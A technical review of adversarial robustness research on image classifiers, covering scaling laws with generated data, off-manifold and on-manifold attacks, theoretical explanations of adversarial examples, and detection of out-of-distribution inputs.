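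Earlier the same year, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues had also trained on images from generative models. They argue that generated images are more diverse than altered images and "help densify the image manifold". If so, they fill the gaps that the covering calculation describes.

Generated images help even though a generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier and can't add information that they don't contain. A classifier trained on adversarially perturbed versions of those pictures hundreds of times starts to memorise them, whereas a generator can supply a new picture at every step. The classifier also learns the generator's own way of interpolating between pictures. A generator probably helps little with valid images unlike any in its training set, because it is unlikely to produce them.

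Better generators have led to more robust classifiers. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained classifiers with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, reaching 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

Once the generator exists, a classifier can be trained without real images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained one entirely on generated images, and it scored 71.7%. They trained their best networks on one real image for every seven generated ones.

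### Scaling laws

Networks, datasets and generators have all improved at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from data. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the three separately. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, of differing quality. The networks saw almost every image only once, so adding to the dataset meant adding new images, not repeating old ones.

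For images of a given quality, they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

```
L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E
```

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Adding images shrinks only the middle term. If β were 0.5, for example, four times as many images would halve that term, but the loss could never fall below A/N^α + E. A larger network reduces the first term, but under this formula only better images reduce E.

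The best way to use additional computing power depends on the quality of the generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. With good images (an FID of 1.76), the best use of ten times as much computation is a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images (an FID of 35.54), the best network is about 5.4 times as large and the best dataset only 1.9 times as large, because each extra image improves the network less.

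By this measure, earlier researchers had made their networks too large and their training sets too small. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues, but trained a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, about one point higher. With more computation, they reached 73.71%, which was still the top score on RobustBench in spring 2026.

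The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting near that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billion times fewer. Adversarial training accounts for part of this computation, since each of their updates took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

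The forecast is uncertain because it extends a billionfold beyond the data. The formula came from a single family of networks on a single dataset, and a better design or training method could follow a different curve. E is also an estimate from curves that had not yet flattened, and two versions of the formula give 0.48 and 0.52 for perfect images. The forecast is better evidence that existing methods are inefficient than that 90% is a permanent limit.

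### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the predicted limit came from a flaw in the formula or in the test. The perturbations usually allowed on CIFAR-10 are meant to be too small to change an image's true class. If they sometimes do change it, even a perfect classifier would appear to make errors.

Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, and said whether their confidence was high or low. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 630 of these images before any attack. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked versions too. The three people then labelled the originals.

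On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower than on the original images, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, including a picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, they could see no clear object.

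This result may be surprising, since most adversarial examples look unchanged to people, but the network's robustness helps explain it. Meaningless speckle can fool an ordinary network, but most speckle has little effect on a robust one, so an attacker has to change features that people also use. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a few changed edges can turn a blurry deer into a blurry horse.

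| | All 10,000 test images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimate for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate for people assumes that they would correctly label every attacked image that the network labelled correctly, but nobody checked this. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how well people resist attacks. Attacks designed to fool people might succeed more often.

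The 90.46% figure is very close to the limit the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both the figure and the formula. The support is modest, because the study had only three participants, all from the team. They saw the original images after the attacked ones, which may have made the originals easier to recognise. Some images may also have been hard to read even before the attack. AutoAttack would alter the images differently for another network, so the set of invalid images would also be different.

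Still, the drop in all three people's accuracy is good evidence that the benchmark contains some impossible cases. Invalid images could also affect training. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can produce them, which would teach a network to label something that looks like a horse as a deer.

The network remains far from human performance even when the impossible cases are excluded. By the same rule, 1,902 of the images it misclassified, or 19% of the whole test set, were still readable.

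### Can adversarial training scale to photographs?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that adversarial training "cannot scale to datasets with a large (intrinsic) dimension" because of blind spots. They thought this explained why the method had achieved so little on ImageNet.

Robust accuracy has since risen substantially on both of the datasets they had in mind. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 to 73.71%. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues reached 37.3% under PGD at their best epoch in 2020, and the leading network in spring 2026 reached 59.68% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a harder test. The ImageNet leader is also a larger network with an extra stage of training, so its gain can't all be due to data. Still, the method has scaled to a considerable extent, contrary to the claim that it couldn't.

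The covering calculation shows where the 2019 argument goes wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 300 million different generated images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. In a 20-dimensional cube, that increase would only reduce the radius needed for full coverage from 0.29 to 0.19, and balls of radius 0.05 would still cover no more than three parts in a trillion of the cube. If networks were robust only inside the balls, the extra images would have made almost no difference. Much of the robustness on test images must therefore come from generalising between training images, and more data evidently improves that generalisation.

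The number of pixels in ImageNet images may also matter less than Zhang and colleagues feared. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that natural images of a single ImageNet class vary along roughly 20 dimensions, about as many as images of a CIFAR-10 class, even though each ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels.

A weaker form of the claim, that no practical training set removes all the blind spots, has held up better. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues tested lost 26 points of robust accuracy on shifted images. Generated images that imitate CIFAR-10 can make a network more robust on similar photographs without making it more robust on foggy ones. If the scaling forecast is even roughly right, further gains from data and computation alone will be slow and very expensive.

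Salvatore and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the remaining errors. They measured the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, rather than how well the training images cover the natural images. To sample this set for "cat", they started with random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with that much confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, natural images of one class vary in about 10 dimensions.

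A set that extends in almost every direction is close to any image, so a small perturbation can move the image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust network's sets had far more dimensions than natural images do. On this view, a network also needs to learn what isn't a cat, and more pictures of cats may be an inefficient way to teach that.

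The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational, and the confidence threshold makes it harder to interpret. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident. A 90% threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of inputs for a robust network than for an ordinary one, which could account for part of the difference in dimension.

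## Do successful perturbations leave the data manifold?

Nearly all successful perturbations leave the data manifold, but so does almost any small change to an image's pixel values, including random noise that fools no network. It's harder to tell whether attacks succeed because they leave the manifold. Theorists have proved that attacks can succeed for this reason in simple networks. But experiments have also found errors on the manifold itself, and two rival explanations of adversarial examples don't involve a manifold.

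### Codimension

A manifold's codimension is the dimension of the space around it minus the dimension of the manifold. For example, a line in a plane has codimension 1. CIFAR-10 images lie in a 3,072-dimensional space, so if the images of one class vary along about 20 dimensions, their manifold has a codimension of about 3,050.

Training data that lie on a thin set leave a classifier unconstrained in most directions. Suppose the first input of every training example is +1 or −1, depending on its class, and all the other inputs are zero. A linear classifier starts with random weights of about ±0.018, a typical size for 3,072 inputs, and training raises the first weight to 2. The other weights multiply only zeros, so they don't affect the training loss and keep their random starting values.

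A positive example now has a score of 2. With only one other input, an attacker who left the first input alone would have to change the other by 2/0.018, or about 111, to flip the label. With 3,071 other inputs, changing each by 0.036 in the right direction is enough.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell saw this effect in neural networks. They trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each, then progressively added input dimensions where every training point had the value zero. The networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, even though the training points densely covered the circles. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly, because moving a point away from the plane of the circles doesn't bring it closer to the wrong circle.

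Adversarial training only partly solved the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested it on two-dimensional versions of the parallel sheets from their theorem, with 450 training points close enough together for balls of radius 1 around them to cover both sheets. After PGD training with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1, perturbations smaller than 1 could still make the network misclassify points, and the size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 points helped, mainly at low codimension, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450.

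A robust classifier must be right at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the surrounding space, and balls around the training points can cover the manifold while missing nearly all of the tube. For example, suppose the manifold is a two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, and the training points lie on a grid just fine enough for balls of radius ε to cover the sheet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube, which is 0.1% when d is 3,072.

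They also measured the direction of single-step attacks on the circle networks. Most were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, which they take as evidence that adversarial perturbations point away from the manifold. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of random directions that would also be within 10° (calculated for this report).

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
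|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension, the attacks are no closer to perpendicular than random directions are. At codimension 1 they are clearly closer, but there the perpendicular direction is also the direct route to the other circle. The angles are therefore weak evidence about why attacks work, and the steady loss of robustness as the codimension rises is much better evidence.

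### Weights that training never changes

The leftover weights in the linear example also exist in a simple kind of neural network, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

```
N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + ... + u_m · max(0, w_m·x)
```

The training data lie in a flat subspace of codimension ℓ in the d-dimensional input space. The sign of the network's output N(x) gives the label of an input x. Training changes only the first-layer weights w, which start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d.

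Each training example changes a neuron's weights by some multiple of the example itself. Because every example lies in the subspace, every update does too, and the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. At any point in the subspace, the gradient of N perpendicular to the subspace therefore has a length of at least

```
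√( kℓ / (2md) )
```

where k is the number of neurons active at that point. This holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights.

Real images lie only roughly in a flat subspace, but Melamed and colleagues find that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072, ℓ = 3,072 − 216 = 2,856 and half the neurons active, the gradient is at least 0.48 long. If the gradient stayed constant, a perpendicular move of about 2 units would reduce a score of 1 to zero. By comparison, an input whose entries are all about 1 in size has a length of about 55.

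A large gradient doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient can change as the input moves. A second theorem proves that one exists by giving a single direction, perpendicular to the subspace, that flips the label of any point in the subspace if the attacker moves far enough. Only the distance varies between inputs. The direction that turns a positive label negative is the sum of the leftover weights of the neurons with negative u, minus the sum of those of the neurons with positive u.

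The second theorem requires the codimension to be much larger than the number of neurons:

```
ℓ ≥ 32 · (m - 1) · log(m²d)
```

For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, this limits the hidden layer to eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their proof. The bound on the distance is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the sign the attacker needs, the bound for a score of 1 is about 47 units, not much less than the length of the input. The theorem is more useful for showing how a weakness can survive training than for predicting how large a perturbation a real network would withstand.

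The mechanism suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, so that the part training leaves unchanged is small. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/(d√2), the perpendicular gradient is at most 1/√d, and an attacker needs a perturbation about as large as the input.

The other remedy is ℓ2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The data contribute no gradient in the perpendicular directions, so after T steps with learning rate η and penalty λ, the leftover weights have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. If ηλ is 0.0001, they fall to less than 1% of their original size after 50,000 steps.

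Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Starting with smaller first-layer weights made the network harder to fool with perturbations that were perpendicular to the subspace or unrestricted. It made almost no difference to attacks confined to the subspace, where training had adjusted the weights.

Adversarial training should also help, because PGD moves the training images off the subspace and the updates can then change the leftover weights. In a flat subspace, the perpendicular directions are the same everywhere, so removing a weakness near the training images also removes it far from them. On a curved manifold, these directions vary, so protection learned in one region may not carry over to another. That could help explain why robustness declines with distance from the training data, but the theorems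 don't cover curved manifolds, which Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An attacker can also search for errors without leaving the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared these on-manifold attacks with ordinary ones. This required a dataset with a known manifold, so they made one from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers describe each letter's transformation, and a program can turn those numbers into an image.

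Their ordinary attack was PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the pixel values. Their on-manifold attack used the same search but changed the numbers that generate the image:

```
maximise over ζ   L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ),   with every |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3
```

Here z is the list of numbers that defines the original image, dec is the program that draws an image from such a list, and f is the classifier. The result is always another transformed letter without added speckle.

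The true manifold is unknown for handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of faces (CelebA), so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class and used it in place of the drawing program. The separation was meant to prevent an attack from turning a 5 into a real 6, for example. The on-manifold adversarial examples differed from the original images in ways a person could describe, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

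Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary attacks move an image off the manifold by looking for the nearest point on it. For the synthetic letters, they searched for the transformation that best reproduced the attacked image. For EMNIST, they found the point closest to the attacked image in the flat subspace through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours. In both cases, the distance to the manifold was almost exactly the length of the perturbation, and for the synthetic letters the nearest point was nearly always the original image. They concluded that ordinary attacks move images off the manifold almost at right angles to it.

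Random noise would also leave the manifold. Each image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace and more than 99% outside a six-dimensional one. The measurement shows that successful perturbations leave the manifold, but leaving it can't be enough to fool a network, because random perturbations of the same size rarely fool one.

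The difference between on-manifold and ordinary attacks was clearer when Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000. With more images, the networks made fewer errors on unaltered test images, and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the networks also had adversarial training, in which case more images improved resistance. This fits the earlier finding that robust learning needs more data.

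Training on on-manifold attacks improved accuracy on unaltered images, especially when training images were few. The gain was largest for the synthetic letters, smaller for EMNIST, and nearly absent for Fashion-MNIST, where the generators imitated the data less well. Replacing the generators with worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the gain on both real datasets. Ordinary adversarial training improved robustness to ordinary attacks, but it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many synthetic letters to match the accuracy of non-adversarial training on unaltered images. Combining the two kinds of adversarial training gave results in between, with higher accuracy on unaltered images and less robustness than ordinary adversarial training alone.

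Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes that a search finds. On this view, a blind-spot attack first moves a digit image along the manifold by lowering its contrast, then moves it off the manifold.

Much of this evidence comes from small images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this study and earlier ones used synthetic data and small datasets. It also reports experiments on more realistic data. According to Melamed and colleagues, the decision boundary in those experiments lies so close to the manifold that a tiny step off it changes the label.

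### Errors on concentric spheres

An attack can succeed without leaving the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The spheres make up the whole data manifold, and a point's distance from the centre determines its class.

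Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

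An error can be that rare and still be close to almost every point because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Nearly all of such a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one chooses as north. Suppose that a network misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. These errors would be farthest from the other points if they formed a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, even that cap would reach almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

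Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a limit on the average distance to the nearest error, for any model that classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly. The limit is approximately

```
Φ⁻¹(p) / √n
```

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, it is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit, so for their error rates they were about as robust as they could be.

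A second network shows how errors can go undetected. It squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it is perfect only if each of 500 coefficients lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, but most of its coefficients were outside that range. On a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards the axes whose coefficients are too high. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution.

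Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres are badly undersampled. Each sphere has 499 dimensions and a codimension of only 1, nearly the opposite of photographs. Even 50 million points cover it only very sparsely. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors.

The lack of data isn't the whole explanation, though, because classifying points by whether their length exceeds 1.15 would produce no errors and withstand any perturbation smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that even a modest training set is enough for a nearly perfect robust classifier. Its method connects points closer together than a threshold. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 = 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. With a threshold slightly above 1.41,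 the inner points all connect to one another and the outer points stay isolated.

The limit for spheres also doesn't explain why networks are weak on real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the images but was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. MNIST networks could therefore become much more robust without making fewer mistakes on clean images, and adversarial training has produced gains of this kind.

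### How large is the set of confident "cats"?

As mentioned earlier, Salvatore and colleagues blame adversarial examples on the size of the region of image space that a network labels, say, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They measured the region's effective dimension with the participation ratio, using samples that had started as random noise:

```
dimension = (λ₁ + ... + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + ... + λ_D²)
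```

The λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, since one direction has most of the variance.

| Inputs | Participation ratio | Estimate from nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
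| Confident region, most robust networks of 18 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Confident region, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The confident regions of an ordinary ImageNet network had more than 130,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528. In CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions, the region for "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 effective dimensions, and so did the region for a meaningless string of letters.

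To link dimension to fragility, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

```
(D - d)/6  +  max(0, √(d/6) - R)²
```

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. They draw the radii evenly from between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. For d = 10 and D = 3,072, the first term is 3,062/6 = 510 and the second is zero. That is about the squared distance between two random images, which is 512. For d = 3,060, the terms are 2 and 11, and the total is 13. (Salvatore and colleagues give a value of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, but their formula gives 11.)

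The toy model captures a trend but not the size of real attacks. A squared distance of 13 is a distance of 3.6, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7. In the model, a perturbation within that budget could not move an average image to the ellipsoid, yet ordinary networks have 0% robust accuracy at that budget.

High dimension doesn't guarantee closeness either. A classifier could be confident whenever the first pixel value is above 0.9 and ignore the other 3,071 values. Its confident region would extend fully in 3,071 directions, but an image whose first pixel value is 0.1 could enter it only if that value changed by more than 0.8. Any region where a network's confidence exceeds 90% has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, because confidence varies continuously. If it is 91% at one point, it is above 90% throughout some small ball around that point.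 The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, which depends on how the experimenters collected them.

This is a problem for samples that start as noise. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins. If the network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their dimension must be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. In the experiments, the distance the noise had to move fell towards zero as the measured dimension rose. Salvatore and colleagues treat this as a second confirmed prediction, but dimension and distance may partly measure the same thing.

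They repeated the distance measurement for trucks, starting from natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks. The repeat measurement makes the distances more relevant to real attacks, but it doesn't provide a separate estimate of the regions' dimension.

The 18 networks also differ in design and training, and none was trained to have smaller regions. For the leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, the search produced no samples for horses.

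Comparing classes within one network avoids some of these problems. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some of the samples for horses, dogs and deer looked recognisable, and those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples for every class looked like noise. These examples suggest that a smaller region goes with a more human-like representation of the class. A direct test would be to train a network to shrink its confident regions and then measure whether attacks succeed less often.

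### Fragile features and superposition

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that help predict the class but people can't see. A network trained only for accuracy will use any helpful pattern, including one that a tiny change can reverse. The ten weak inputs in the earlier logistic regression example behave this way.

Their best-known evidence comes from training on wrong labels. An experimenter perturbs a picture of a dog until one network classifies it as a cat, labels the result "cat", and trains a second network on many such pictures. Almost every label looks wrong to a person, yet the second network learns to classify clean pictures correctly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, include this among six observations that any theory of adversarial examples should explain.

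The leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied can't explain how a network trained on perturbations learns to classify clean pictures. These weights act only in directions in which real images don't vary, so learning from those directions wouldn't help on clean pictures. The perturbations must also contain something that real cats have in common. Leftover weights also don't easily explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that many adversarial examples fool separately trained networks, because the weights come from each network's own random initialization.

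Fragile features can't explain the experiment with the circles. The added inputs were zero in every training example, so they contained no information about the class, but adding them made the networks easier to attack. Smaller starting weights helped against attacks outside the subspace but not against attacks within it, which also suggests that leftover weights are responsible.

Gorton and Lewis favour a different account based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Interference is usually small because few features are present in any one input, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "cat", although each contributes only 0.005. Many small pixel changes add up in the same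 way in a linear model.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. A network packs in more features, which increases superposition, when each feature is rarer in the training data. They therefore varied how often each feature appeared, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the non-robust network they examined as in the robust one.

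All 100 inputs vary in these experiments, so an attacker has no untrained directions to use. Superposition can therefore produce adversarial examples without the mechanism that Melamed and colleagues describe. It could also explain the experiment with wrong labels if, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful on clean images.

The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal values from a small number of features, to versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, that had been adversarially trained with different budgets. The internal values of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild. They interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. But a robust network might retain less detail about each image, which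 could also make its internal values easier to rebuild. They had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

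## Can inputs far from the training data be rejected or moved back?

A system can reject inputs that look unfamiliar, or alter them to resemble its training data before classifying them. Networks trained to reject unfamiliar inputs resist attacks much better than ordinary networks, but attackers can still get many such inputs accepted. When researchers attack the image generator that alters the inputs and the classifier together, this defense protects less well than the best adversarial training. Rejection can't fix blind spots, because they contain valid inputs that the system is supposed to classify.

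### A second target

A detector usually computes a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The score comes from a neural network, so a small perturbation can change it, just as it can change a label. An attacker can therefore make the detector accept an outlier (an input that belongs to none of the classifier's classes) or reject a valid input. Sehwag and colleagues used such perturbations to get two detectors to accept outliers. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks leave out attacks, so a detector can score well on them and still be vulnerable.

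Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose three familiar images get confidence scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two outliers get 0.80 and 0.30. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. If an attacker raises the outliers' scores to 0.95 and 0.85, the familiar image scores higher in only three pairs, and the AUC falls to 50%. An attack that raises every outlier's score above every familiar image's reduces the AUC to 0%.

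### Low confidence throughout the ball

Hein and colleagues had trained a network to have low confidence at the worst point near each noise image. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined this with ordinary adversarial training and used photographs as outliers. Their method, RATIO, minimises

```
      E over (x, y) from D_in   [ max over z within ε_in of x    L(y, f(z)) ]
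+ λ · E over x from D_out       [ max over z within ε_out of x   L(u, f(z)) ]
```

The first line is adversarial training on the familiar data, D_in. In the second line, D_out is a collection of outliers and u gives every class the same probability, so the loss is high wherever the network is confident. With ten classes, this loss is 2.30 when the network gives every class a probability of 10%, and 4.15 when it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The inner maximum finds the point in the ball around each outlier where the prediction is farthest from uniform. The weight of the outliers is λ.

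The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The attacker could change familiar images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 and outliers by up to 1.0. The outliers came from datasets that Augustin and colleagues had not used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC, unaltered outliers | AUC, attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Low confidence on outliers only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
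| Low confidence in balls around outliers | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO (0.25 on familiar images) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training alone made the network worse at recognising unaltered outliers. RATIO matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training and had higher clean accuracy, even though it trained with half the attack budget on familiar images. Training on balls around outliers produced 52.3% robust accuracy without any attacks on familiar images, so the outliers evidently help with familiar images too. Augustin and colleagues think the additional images reduce overfitting, which is consistent with RATIO's robustness peaking at the end of training instead of declining beforehand.

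The method works less well with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the same version of RATIO had an AUC of 86.9% on unaltered outliers and 54.5% on attacked ones.

### Confidence that fades as the perturbation grows

Adversarial training asks for a confident, correct answer everywhere in the ε-ball and asks for nothing outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this is why networks fail just beyond the ball. They instead train the network to become less confident as the perturbation δ grows, so that the system can reject attacked images. The target probabilities are

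```
target = λ · (100% on the correct label) + (1 - λ) · (equal probability on every label)

λ = (1 - min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^10
```

With ten classes, a perturbation of one tenth of the budget gives a λ of 0.35 and a target of 41% for the correct label. At half the budget, the target is close to 10%. Half of each training batch is clean images with their usual labels, so the network still learns to be confident on those.

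Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They then measured the error rate among images that an attacker could get past the threshold, and they applied the same kind of rejection to adversarially trained networks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

| Test | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
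|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 18.3% errors | 6.7% errors |
| ℓ∞ 0.03, the training budget | 59.9% errors | 68.4% errors |
| ℓ∞ 0.06 | 90.3% errors | 92.4% errors |
| ℓ2 2 | 98.3% errors | 52.2% errors |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 72.3% errors | 23.0% errors |
| Attacks that start from random images | 72.5% accepted | 0.0% accepted |

The method rejected every attacked random image, although it was trained without outliers. It was also more robust than adversarial training to kinds of perturbation absent from training, but less robust to the attack used to train both.

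On MNIST, both methods trained with a budget of 0.3. At 0.4, the adversarially trained network had a 100% error rate and the confidence-calibrated one had 11.9%. A blind-spot attack that brightens a digit's background by 0.1 and then uses the full 0.3 stays within 0.4 of the original, so the calibrated network would probably stop most such attacks. But it might also reject the brightened digit before any attack, because it is trained to have only about 12% confidence on adversarial perturbations of size 0.1. Stutz and colleagues didn't test this case.

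Their tests also show why such networks are hard to evaluate. On photographs of house numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across 84 attack runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so the best single attack found nearly all the errors. When different attacks succeed on different images, an attack that nobody has tried could easily find more errors.

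### Guarantees for outliers

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on a network's confidence within an ℓ∞ ball around each outlier, and trained the network to lower that limit. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, and a ball of radius 0.01, the AUC was 85.6% on unaltered outliers and 48.2% under attack. No attack within that radius could reduce it below 42.3%. The intervals become too wide in deep networks, so the network had to be fairly shallow, and its clean accuracy was 90.1%.

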